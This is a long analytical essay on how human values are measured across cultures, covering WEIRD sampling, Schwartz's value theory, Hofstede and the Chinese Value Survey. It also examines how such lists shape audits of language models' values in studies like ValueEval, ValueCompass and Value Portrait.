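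In Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, laboratories repeated a set of published psychology experiments in many countries, using the same materials. For many of the effects, they found little difference between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples and others. Narrow samples may therefore be fairly harmless for a good part of experimental psychology.

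There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to values. The first is that an experiment usually measures a difference between groups of people in the same place. Suppose people rate how willing they are to help a stranger on a six-point scale, and a short film about kindness raises the average from 3.0 to 3.5 in one country and from 4.5 to 5.0 in another. A replication project would report that the film has the same effect in both countries. But the countries are 1.5 points apart in willingness to help, and researchers who study values are usually interested in that gap.

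A replication project also reuses existing questions, so, like factor analysis, it can't reveal a value that they leave out.

### Failures that may go unpublished

Recounts of published articles cannot detect publication bias in the strict sense. Validation studies test whether a questionnaire works in a new country, and a recount would miss any that failed and went unpublished.

Researchers would have to follow validation studies from the planning stage to measure this bias, and compare how often successes and failures are published. The figures from the Sydney hospital's ethics committee, described earlier, came from this kind of comparison. Without such figures for a questionnaire, a long list of countries where it has worked is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many attempts the list leaves out.

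### Dividing the world in two

The term WEIRD makes it easy to treat everyone else as a single group. In *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, Krys, de Almeida and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects. They found that psychologists who look beyond WEIRD societies mostly study Confucian ones, such as those of East Asia, and tend to generalise from them to "non-WEIRD" cultures as a whole. Central Asia, Middle Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific Islands barely appeared in the research. Adding a Japanese sample to an American one would make a questionnaire look less WEIRD, but most of the world would still be unrepresented.

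The label also hides differences within countries. These can be larger than the differences between countries, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. For example, students in Delhi count as non-WEIRD, but they may have more in common with students in London than with farmers in Bihar.

Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023) argue in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* that the original WEIRD critique was too narrow. They count at least four overlapping problems, including the lack of diversity among participants. The item pool of a value questionnaire can also be narrow, even when the participants are varied.

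### The people in AI datasets

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a leading venue for research on whether AI systems treat people fairly. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed the 416 papers it published from 2018 to 2022. They analysed the 128 that used data about people and made clear which countries those people came from.

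In 84% of these papers, all participants were from Western countries, and in 63% all were from the United States. Nine papers studied only people from elsewhere. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, 76% of comparable papers from 2016 to 2020 had only Western participants.

Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 93.6% of all participants. But they counted a dataset's participants again each time another paper used it, so a few large American surveys dominate the total. The 84% figure is a better guide because it counts each paper once.

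Much of the narrowness comes from the data. Of the 128 papers, 90 relied entirely on existing datasets. The most common were Adult, an American dataset on income (23 papers), and COMPAS, on whether American defendants reoffend (21 papers). Germany had the second-highest number of papers, largely because 13 of them used the same set of German credit records. Several of the preference-data audits described in the previous section also shared a dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, so their findings depend on the choices of the same crowdworkers.

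Septiandri and colleagues conclude that only researchers who gathered their own data from local people added diversity, but in their own test, papers with newly collected data were only slightly less Western, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 35 papers relied entirely on such data, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Whose values alignment researchers mean

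Alignment research aims to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that 79% of the 94 alignment papers they read neither defined nor described values, and that 91% named no particular group whose values an AI system should follow.

In 82% of the papers, researchers used preferences as a proxy for values. Typically, a person or another model picks the better of two replies, and the researchers treat the choice as evidence of what people value. Smart and colleagues quote one unusually frank paper, in which a team at OpenAI writes that it aligned its model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

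The sample of papers is also skewed. Smart and colleagues chose four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept the 94 that treated values as a central topic. A paper on values that cites none of the four could not be selected, just as philosophy published outside Obi and colleagues' nine journals could not be.

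Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers citing them are likely to rely on preferences. The 82% figure may therefore reflect the choice of starting papers more than alignment research as a whole. The 79% figure is less affected by that choice, because an author who trains a model on preferences can still explain what values are.

It has a different weakness, which is that the two annotators who read each paper often disagreed. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the percentages they list for the individual questions average about 70%. On whether a paper defined values, pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time. If each had answered "no" at random for 79% of papers, they would have agreed 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only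 0.22 for this question and 0.30 for whether a paper stated whose values it meant.

Even so, most papers probably do lack a definition of values. If 79% is the share of "no" among all the annotators' answers, both annotators must have said "no" for about two thirds of the papers, which is a clear majority even if every disputed paper did define values. The exact percentage is less reliable, and so are the answers to subtler questions. The annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing.

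### Wealth and being Western

An AI model can also match some populations better than others. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) put 47 questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct. Nationally representative samples in 64 countries and territories had answered the same questions between 2017 and 2022.

For each question, the researchers compared the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match the population's, and divided it by the largest possible distance. For example, if the model always chose the first of four options and everyone in a country chose the second, the result would be one third.

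Henrich has argued against analyzing the letters of WEIRD separately, because the acronym was meant to raise awareness and no firm theory supports each letter. Qi and colleagues nevertheless did this to see which letters mattered. When the model played an average person in an unnamed country, its answers were closer to those of countries that scored higher on each of the five qualities. Because these qualities tend to go together, the researchers put them all into one regression, which estimates the contribution of each with the others held constant. Only wealth and being Western still predicted a closer match. Wealth had the larger coefficient, at -0.47 compared with -0.32 for being Western. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance between the model's answers and a country's.

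Wealth's lead of 0.15 could easily be chance, because the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 for each coefficient. The stronger finding is that being Western does not explain the whole pattern. When Qi and colleagues grouped countries by how the model's answers differed from theirs, the model matched a group with major East Asian societies and Russia about as well as the group with the United States and Western Europe. This fits the warning from Krys and colleagues, because an auditor who compared only American and East Asian answers would miss the populations that the model matches worst.

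Telling the model which country to imitate brought its answers slightly closer to that country's. This reduced the advantage of rich and Western countries but did not remove it.

The study covers a single model, now several generations old. Qi and colleagues chose it because newer ones such as GPT-4 gave extreme probabilities and more often refused to answer. The comparison also assumes that people in all countries use the answer scales in the same way. If people in poorer countries choose the ends of a scale more readily, their answers could be further from the model's even where their values match. Although the survey's samples represent whole populations, the ranking of countries depends on the choice of 47 questions.

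## Schwartz's theory of basic values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested his list of values on teachers and students in dozens of countries, sampling far more of the world than most psychologists do. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) calls it probably the most widespread classification of values in natural language processing, the branch of AI that builds programs to handle text. Schwartz's tests give good evidence that people in many countries arrange the listed values in a similar way, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

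### Rokeach's 36 values

Schwartz built on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 published a survey with two lists of 18 values. One list covers desirable end states, such as world peace, and the other covers ways of behaving, such as being honest. Respondents rank each list from most to least important.

Rokeach had no theory of which kinds of values exist, so he aimed for broad coverage. As Schwartz (1994) recounts in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Rokeach gathered values from the literature, from interviews with people in Michigan and from words for personality traits. He then cut this large pool to 36 values that differed in meaning and correlated as little as possible.

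Values could be lost at either stage. The pool might have omitted them, and if two values were correlated among the people Rokeach tested, one would look redundant, even if they were not correlated in other populations. Rokeach wanted the list to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable, but wrote that he could not yet claim it was.

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written when the European Social Survey was choosing its questions, Schwartz objects that Rokeach's list of values left out tradition and power. A 1990 factor analysis by Crosby and colleagues, following Rokeach's approach, confirmed seven dimensions of values. Schwartz matched each dimension to values on his own list, but none to tradition or power. If Rokeach's items barely touched on these two values, the analysis could not have produced a dimension for either.

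### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz kept Rokeach's idea that values are guiding principles, but he started from a theory. He reasoned that every person and society has to meet biological needs, coordinate with other people, and ensure that groups survive. In his theory, values are goals that express these requirements in words, and he derived ten broad values from the requirements.

| Value | Goal | Examples from Schwartz's survey |
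|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | ambitious, capable |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | national security, social order |
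| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break norms | obedient, honouring parents and elders |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | helpful, loyal |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, protecting the environment |

Schwartz also consulted religious and philosophical writing and value questionnaires from several cultures, including a Chinese one described in the next section. He reports that virtually every item in the questionnaires fits one of the ten values. This is some evidence that the ten values are comprehensive, but they are so broad that a coder can fit almost any item into one of them.

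Schwartz's list fills most of the gaps in Value Imprint. It has a category for tradition, and its items include loyalty, obedience and devoutness. Filial piety appears only as a single item under conformity. An auditor could report it by counting individual items, but an auditor who counts only the ten values would record a son's care for his father as conformity or benevolence.

The first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, had 56 items. Respondents rated each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important) and -1 (opposed to my values). Schwartz preferred ratings to Rokeach's rankings partly because colleagues abroad could then add local values without affecting the scores of the existing ones. The -1 rating let respondents reject a value that another culture admires.

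### The circle

Schwartz's theory also predicts how the ten values relate to each other. Someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. But success tends to bring status, so achievement is compatible with power. Schwartz used such relations to arrange the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

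The values are arranged in a circle in the order self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one segment. Two dimensions summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

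The theory predicts that if an opinion correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives an example from the European Social Survey, which asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who cared more about hedonism and universalism tended to agree, while those who cared more about tradition and conformity tended to disagree.

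### Does the arrangement hold across countries?

*Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz's first large test of the theory, used data from 20 countries. Schwartz concluded that most of the values had reasonably similar meanings in most groups. By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. School teachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42, so the data covered many countries but few kinds of people. Schwartz limits the test to contemporary literate cultures.

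For each sample, Schwartz drew a map with a point for each item. The more similarly people rated two items, the closer together their points were. He counted a value as present if he could draw a boundary around a group of points and at least 70% of them represented items he had assigned to that value in advance.

All ten values had separate regions in 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight were separate and two were mixed. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so mixing between neighbours is a minor problem for the theory. In 84% of the samples, each value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour.

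The two broad dimensions appeared even more consistently. The one from openness to conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one from self-enhancement to self-transcendence in 94.

To test the exact order, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values it would take to turn a sample's circle into the ideal one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample needed fewer than seven, which would happen less than 5% of the time with a random order. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Students in India needed 6.5 swaps. Within China, the fit ranged from good to barely better than chance, with three samples of teachers needing 1.5, 5 and 6 swaps.

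Individual items were less stable than the broad pattern. In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz and Sagiv found that about 16% of items (about nine of the 56) fell outside their expected value in the average sample. "Healthy" and "self-respect" were among the items whose meaning varied from place to place. Schwartz later scored only the 46 items with consistent meanings.

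These maps correspond roughly to configural invariance, because Schwartz checked only whether the same items grouped together in each sample. They suggest that Poles and Brazilians both distinguish tradition from stimulation, but they cannot show that Poles care more about tradition than Brazilians do. That comparison needs scalar invariance, which universalism often failed to reach under the traditional test, even within Europe.

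One obstacle to comparing averages is that some people rate nearly everything as important. Schwartz's correction is to subtract each person's average answer across all items from their score for each value, so that the scores show which values matter more to that person than others. This removes a shift that affects every item equally, but not one that affects a single value. Suppose a translation raises a country's answers to the three universalism items by 0.8 points and leaves the other 18 items of the short questionnaire unchanged. The average over all 21 items rises by 3 × 0.8 / 21, or about 0.11, so the corrected universalism score is still about 0.69 too high.

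### A simpler questionnaire

People with little or no schooling found the first survey difficult because it asked them to rate abstract words as guiding principles, an unusual task. Schwartz and his colleagues therefore wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people and asks "How much like you is this person?" The item "protecting the environment", for example, became a description of a man who strongly believes that people should care for nature. The researchers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

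When Schwartz wrote his proposal to the European Social Survey, he had results from 31 samples in 18 countries. Nearly all came close to the expected circle. The exceptions were the Black respondents in a representative South African sample and a group of 12-year-old Ugandan girls. A few values were hard to tell apart in both groups, but they still fitted much better than samples from the same countries had with the older survey.

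The improvement suggests that part of the earlier misfit came from the questionnaire and not from the respondents' values. A researcher with only the first survey might have concluded that Ugandans organize their values differently, when many had struggled with the task.

The new questionnaire is easier to answer, but it could not add values missing from the old survey, because its portraits are based on that survey's items and on the definitions of the same ten values.

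### From ten values to 19

The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the number of values depends on where researchers draw the lines. Schwartz called his own division arbitrary in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into 19 values.

Schwartz and his colleagues split several of the broad values. Universalism became concern for all people, concern for nature, and tolerance; security became personal security and societal security. They also named two areas near the old boundaries. Face, or protecting one's public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conformity and benevolence in later drawings of the circle.

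Some of the finer distinctions matter for predicting opinions. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but concern for their own safety did not predict this view, a difference that a single security score would have hidden.

The researchers looked for signs of their new values in 344 maps from 83 countries, then tested a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The answers supported treating all 19 values as distinct and largely supported their order. But dividing the circle more finely only separates things that were already on it.

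The choice between 10 and 19 values also affects audits. If an auditor counts universalism as one value, it may rank first, but its three parts may each rank lower when counted separately. Value Imprint had the same problem with its single category for justice.

### Could a value be missing?

Schwartz writes that nobody can definitively test whether a list of values is complete, but he offers two pieces of evidence that his is.

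Schwartz invited colleagues abroad to add values that they felt were missing. Researchers in ten countries added up to ten values each. Almost all the additions fell in the region of a suitable existing value, such as chastity in tradition and cleverness in achievement. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. In a later overview, Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries had added values and that they identified no new basic value.

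The maps are the other piece of evidence. When Schwartz removed all the items for a whole side of the circle, such as openness to change, the map had an empty area. With all the items present, he found no large empty areas, so he inferred that no major motivation was missing.

Both tests could miss a value that sits close to an existing one, because a two-dimensional map has to put every item somewhere. Suppose that people who honour their ancestors also tend to respect tradition. An item on ancestors would land in the tradition region, and omitting it would leave no gap because other tradition items would fill the space. Yet honouring ancestors and respecting tradition could differ in ways that matter to an auditor, as personal and societal security turned out to.

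The first test also depends on who added the values. The collaborators were academics who knew the theory, and in 34 of the 44 countries in the 1994 analysis they added none. There may have been nothing missing in those countries, or the collaborators may not have looked very hard.

A more basic limitation is that the theory leaves out spirituality, which Schwartz concluded was not a reliable value across cultures. He had tested it as a possible eleventh value with items such as "a spiritual life" and "meaning in life". These items formed a distinct region in 42% of the samples, even under a relaxed criterion, compared with 60% for conformity, the weakest of the ten values he kept.

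This was a reasonable decision for someone looking for universal values, but it means that a value can be distinct and important in two fifths of the samples and still have no category. Auditors who want to know what matters to a particular community need a different rule, because a search for universals removes the values that set that community apart.

A dictionary would provide a more independent check. Researchers could pick out every word in, for example, a Yoruba dictionary that names something people consider good. They could then ask speakers to rate the words as guiding principles and look for factors in the answers. Since the items would come from the language, a factor unlike any of Schwartz's values could appear. If studies of unrelated languages kept finding the same ten values, the case that his list is complete would be much stronger. The method would still miss values that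 people express only in proverbs or rituals, and researchers would have to decide which words count as values.

### ValueEval: 54 values behind arguments

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) wanted to train programs to recognize the values an argument appeals to. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, they started with the refined theory and compared it with three other lists, including Rokeach's. They added nine values as a result, for a total of 54 values in 20 categories.

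Three crowdworkers then judged each of 5,270 arguments for all 54 values, for a total of about 850,000 judgments. The labels show that the additions mattered. "Have a comfortable life", one of the nine, applied to 20% of the American arguments and 26% of the Chinese ones, making it the third most common value in the American set and the second most common in the Chinese set. "Have an objective view" applied to 13% and 16%, respectively. An auditor using only the refined theory's items would have had no label with either name.

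Comfort could have gone under security, where Kiesel and colleagues put it, so objectivity is a better example of a gap. They gave it and "be logical" a new category, and note that neither is directly related to the three requirements from which Schwartz derived his values. Both may be more common in arguments than in life generally, so their absence could be a gap in a list meant for arguments but not in a list of what people live by.

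The crowdworkers could also comment on missing values, and they sent in 48 descriptions, such as "be fair" and "be modern". Kiesel and colleagues decided that existing values or combinations of them covered most of these, and suggested longer descriptions instead of new entries. This kept the list manageable, but a value like "be modern" may no longer be distinguishable once a coder files it under another value.

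The texts were much less varied than the list. Of the 5,270 arguments, 5,020 were from the United States, 100 each from China and India, and 50 from Africa. "Honouring elders" applied to 1.2% of the American arguments and to none of the others. The Chinese arguments came from popular threads on a question-and-answer website, where topics such as high incomes and online privacy gave people little reason to mention elders. The difference is therefore not evidence that Americans honour their elders more than Chinese people do.

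Mirzakhmedova and colleagues expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments for ValueEval, a 2023 competition in which teams built programs to detect the values. They added comments from a European Union consultation, more Indian arguments, and 279 arguments from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings. The Islamic and Chinese arguments were for testing and validation only. About 85% of the training arguments still came from the original American source.

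The larger collection also kept the same 54 values. ValueEval can therefore measure how well a program trained mostly on American arguments finds those values in an Islamic text, but not whether the text contains others. The crowdworkers judged each value separately and did not have to pick the closest match, so the counts for the listed values don't depend on whether the list is complete. The list would have to be complete to support a claim that these are *the* values behind Islamic or Chinese arguments.

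### ValueCompass: what people want AI to value

ValueCompass compares people's and language models' answers about what an AI system should value. Its two versions use different lists of values, so it is a useful test of how much the choice of list matters.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) describe the earlier version in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize the values discussed in 518 papers on AI alignment, and found 11 that Schwartz's list lacked, such as truthfulness, prudence and interpretability. They added these to his values and merged similar entries to get 49 statements. Then they asked 72 people and five models to what extent AI should, for instance, forgive others and let go of grudges.

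The values that people endorsed most included "prudent", "truthful" and "honest". The first two were among the 11 additions to Schwartz's list, so the researchers would have missed much of what their participants cared about most if they had used his list alone. "Truthful" is close to Schwartz's "honest", but his list has no close match for "prudent" in the sense of analysing information critically.

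The additions have their own skew because they come from papers at leading computer science conferences. The participants lived in North and Central America, Europe, Africa and the Middle East, apart from one who gave no location. A value that matters mainly in East Asia was unlikely to come up at either stage.

The later version, *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), went back to Schwartz's 56 values and surveyed 112 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and India. All five models tested matched people in India least closely, with alignment scores from 0.24 to 0.35. The best model averaged 0.53 over the seven countries.

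Each country had only 16 participants, four for each of the four scenarios, so a few unusual people could change a country's score. The score may also mislead because it is an F1 score, calculated after coding "agree" as 0 and "disagree" as 1. By the usual convention, F1 measures how well two sets of answers match on the items coded 1 and ignores the items that both sides coded 0, which here would be the items both sides agreed with.

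Suppose a model and a country give the same answer on 46 of 56 values. If each rejects 25 values and they share 20 of these, F1 is 0.8. But if the country rejects only five values and the model rejects those five and ten more, F1 is 0.5, even though they still agree on 46. A country where people more readily agree with survey statements would get a low score for that reason alone. The study's other measure, the average distance between answers, also showed a worse match for India than for Germany, but this tendency to agree would affect that measure too.

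The comparison between countries therefore requires people in India and Germany to use the answer scale in the same way, which a test for scalar invariance checks, as well as a universal list. Schwartz's cross-cultural tests don't help much here because he asked people about their own lives, not about what a machine should do. Several participants thought values such as wealth and enjoying life were irrelevant to AI. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their focus is mainly Western and that Schwartz's theory may not cover every value relevant to AI.

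### Value Portrait: values inferred from agreement

Labellers usually decide which value a text expresses by reading it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) thought this invites stereotypes, so in *Value Portrait* they looked instead at who agrees with the text.

Researchers collected 104 questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, and had GPT-4o write five different answers to each. An average of 46 people rated each answer for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in the 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. If those who scored high on tradition tended to agree with an answer, the researchers treated agreement with that answer as a sign of tradition.

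Of the 5,200 pairs of an answer and a value (520 answers with ten values each), 549 met the required correlation of more than 0.3 in either direction. Some of these are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.3, so about 220 pairs would meet the threshold even if no answer were related to any value. The average over many items should be more reliable than any single item.

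Han and colleagues tested texts from two older datasets the same way, and the original labels held up for only 5% of the texts in one and 10% in the other. But the standard is strict, because a text can clearly be about loyalty without loyal people agreeing with it more than others do. When the researchers had GPT-4o write answers to express particular values, only 11% of the answers passed.

They then asked 44 language models how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. The models generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement. People answer in partly the same way. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) describes a similar order of priorities in most of the societies Schwartz studied, usually with benevolence first and power last. A high score for benevolence therefore doesn't distinguish the models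 from most human populations.

Han and colleagues subtract a model's average answer from each score, as Schwartz recommends, so leaving a value off the list can change every corrected score. Suppose the ten values average 4.0 and benevolence scores 5.0, so its corrected score is 1.0. If an eleventh value scored 5.1, the average would rise to 4.1 and the corrected score for benevolence would fall to 0.9. The other nine corrected scores would also fall by 0.1, so the order of the ten would stay the same. A missing value therefore wouldn't affect the finding that models put benevolence above power, but it might affect the finding that benevolence is their top priority, since the missing value could score higher.

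The method makes a different assumption about universality, that agreeing with an answer indicates the same value in everyone. The raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. If traditional people elsewhere would reject an answer that traditional people on Prolific like, the item would measure tradition in one group and something else in the other.

### When models do the labelling

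Auditors increasingly have language models assign value labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models do this by asking them to choose which of Schwartz's ten values best fit each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value.

The 20 models with usable output got their first choice right 68% of the time. About half of the errors were neighbouring values in the circle, twice as many as expected by chance. These confusions often went mainly in one direction. For example, the models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism, so a text demanding equal treatment could be labelled as one about kindness.

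Such errors would distort an audit even if the list were perfect. Universalism and tradition each made up 10% of the texts, but only 5.8% and 6.7% of the models' labels. An auditor who relied on these models would conclude that both values were much rarer than they were.

Chetvergov and colleagues assume that every text has a main value among the ten, and they selected texts that fit this assumption, which may be a larger problem. One model labelled 70,649 candidate texts, and a second model relabelled 43,165 of them with the option of "none". The second model chose "none" for about 19% and agreed with the first on only a third. The researchers kept only the texts on which the models agreed, then had two people choose one of the ten values for each. Even on these texts, the two people chose the same value just 62% of the time.

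Wu and Piper dropped that requirement. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), they took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into all 14 languages, and asked three people per version to write the moral of the story. They compared the resulting 588 human morals with 392 written by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models then judged whether each moral expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, so a moral could have several values or none.

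| Labelling model | Human morals with none of the ten values | Model-written morals with none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The share of human morals that fell outside the list was more than seven times as large when GPT-4o labelled them as when Gemini did. With both labellers, though, people's morals fell outside the list far more often than the models' morals. The models also concentrated on values that were already common among people, such as security and benevolence, and expressed rarer ones, such as power and hedonism, less often.

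Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This may have made the remaining morals more unusual, but the gap under GPT-4o's labels is too large for it to explain. Even if every discarded moral had fitted one of the ten values and its replacement had not, restoring the discarded morals would still leave about 24% of the human morals without a value.

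A moral without a label doesn't necessarily express a value that Schwartz missed. One reader of the Korean story wrote that "Fate always finds you", which may be a belief about how life works rather than a value. Another reader's moral might express acceptance of fate, which Schwartz lists under tradition as "accepting my portion in life". Someone would have to read and sort the unlabelled morals to find out how many express values missing from Schwartz's list.

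## The Chinese Value Survey: a list written from Chinese sources

In the 1980s Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, built a list from values that Chinese scholars proposed. Schwartz, by contrast, drew up his own list and then invited colleagues abroad to add to it. Bond and his colleagues gave the Chinese list to students around the world and compared the results with those of Western surveys. Researchers rarely change the source of a value list on purpose to see how the results differ.

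### Hofstede's four dimensions

The Western results came mainly from the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede. In *The Nationality of Theories*, Hofstede (2019) recalls inheriting more than 100,000 questionnaires on work values from IBM, his former employer. They came from matched samples of employees in 40 countries. He analysed the countries' average answers and found four dimensions:

- Power distance: how far people accept that some have much more power than others.
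- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity.
- Individualism versus collectivism: whether people see themselves mainly as individuals or as members of close groups.
- Masculinity versus femininity: whether a society puts competition and success above modesty and care.

In 1980 Hofstede commented on a conference paper in which Bond compared how students in nine countries answered Rokeach's survey. He suggested also analysing the country averages. *Hofstede's Culture Dimensions* (Hofstede and Bond, 1984) reports that analysis, and Hofstede recalls that the results matched all four of his dimensions.

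This was weak confirmation. Only six countries appeared in both datasets, and with six cases a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Hofstede and Bond compared five factors with four dimensions, so about one of the 20 correlations should have passed that threshold by chance.

They also wondered whether their results agreed because both of them thought like Western researchers. To find out, they needed a list that neither of them would have written.

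### Forty values and 22 countries

The Chinese Value Survey has 40 items, and filial piety is the first. Others include thrift, having few desires, chastity in women, and protecting one's "face", or standing in the eyes of others. Some, such as kindness, tolerance and wealth, would also fit on a Western list.

University students in 22 countries answered the survey. Bond and his collaborators published the results in 1987 under the collective name Chinese Culture Connection. Later accounts mention 23 countries, apparently because Bond added a score for China afterwards. If so, the original analysis of this Chinese list had no sample from mainland China.

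The researchers ran a factor analysis on country averages, so each country counted as one respondent. The resulting factors describe how countries differ, which may not match how people within a country differ. Suppose the average ratings for thrift and tradition are 7 and 5 in country A, but 5 and 7 in country B. Suppose also that within each country, people who rate thrift above the local average tend to rate tradition above its local average. The two ratings are then positively correlated within each country but negatively correlated across country averages.

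The analysis produced four factors, called integration, human-heartedness, moral discipline and Confucian work dynamism. Minkov and Hofstede (2010), in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, report that 20 countries had scores from both surveys. Across these countries, the first three factors each correlated significantly with one of Hofstede's dimensions, and together they matched power distance, individualism and masculinity. Confucian work dynamism matched none of Hofstede's dimensions, and no Chinese factor matched uncertainty avoidance.

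Like Schwartz's list, the Chinese Value Survey included filial piety as an item but did not give it a separate category. The item loaded negatively on the integration factor.

### The factor that Hofstede had missed

Confucian work dynamism contrasts two groups of values:

| One end | Loading | Other end | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.76 | Personal steadiness and stability | -0.76 |
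| Ordering relationships by status | 0.64 | Protecting one's face | -0.72 |
| Thrift | 0.63 | Respect for tradition | -0.62 |
| Having a sense of shame | 0.61 | Returning greetings, favours and gifts | -0.58 |

Bond chose the name because most of these values appear in the teachings of Confucius. A country with a high score gives more weight to persistence and thrift, and less to tradition and face, than one with a low score. It isn't more Confucian, because the values at both ends of the scale are mostly ones Confucius taught.

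The factor also correlated at 0.70 with countries' economic growth from 1965 to 1984. Hofstede had previously found links only with countries' wealth, not their growth. In 1991 he added the factor to his model as a fifth dimension and renamed it long-term versus short-term orientation. East Asian countries tended to score high, continental European ones came in the middle, and English-speaking, African and South Asian ones scored low.

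Hofstede attributes the mismatch between the surveys to their questions. The IBM survey lacked the items that would have revealed the fifth dimension, and the Chinese survey lacked the items for uncertainty avoidance. On this account, a researcher would have needed both lists to find all five dimensions.

### Does the source decide what researchers can find?

A Western list can reveal a "Chinese" dimension. Minkov and Hofstede looked for the fifth dimension in the World Values Survey, which grew out of a European survey. They picked ten questions that resembled the Chinese items, such as whether children should learn thrift, and analysed the averages for 38 countries. They expected one factor but found two, one of which had an absolute correlation of 0.81 with the original dimension across the 13 countries with both scores. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere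 between about 0.5 and 0.9.

A third list gave a similar result. Minkov and Hofstede describe an African Values Survey. Africans proposed its items, and students in 14 countries answered them. Their answers produced a dimension with African countries at the short-term end and East Asian countries at the long-term end.

The source of a list still mattered, because it influences which items people think of including or examining together. Minkov and Hofstede chose their ten questions to resemble a dimension already found with the Chinese list. By their own account, nobody had reported a similar dimension from any other data for about two decades after the 1987 study.

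The other half of Hofstede's explanation is less secure. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* advises researchers to reconsider using uncertainty avoidance and masculinity at all. If uncertainty avoidance is not a sound dimension, the Chinese survey may not have missed anything there. Masculinity is in doubt even though it matched a Chinese factor, so agreement between two lists across 20 countries evidently does not guarantee that a dimension will hold up.

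### Objections to the new factor

Twenty-two countries are very few for an analysis of 40 items. The items form 780 pairs, and with 22 cases a correlation of about 0.42, positive or negative, is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if no two values were related, about 39 pairs would be significant by chance. The 1987 results alone therefore can't establish which values belong together. University students may also differ from the rest of their country, although the World Values Survey results reduce this concern because they come from nationally representative samples.

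Critics also doubt that the fifth dimension makes sense. Minkov and Hofstede concede that no interpretation fully explains why thrift and persistence go together, or why they oppose tradition, personal stability and helping others. They also concede that "Confucian" is a poor label. On their 100-point scale, Albania scores 71 and Kyrgyzstan 74, well above the United States at 39.

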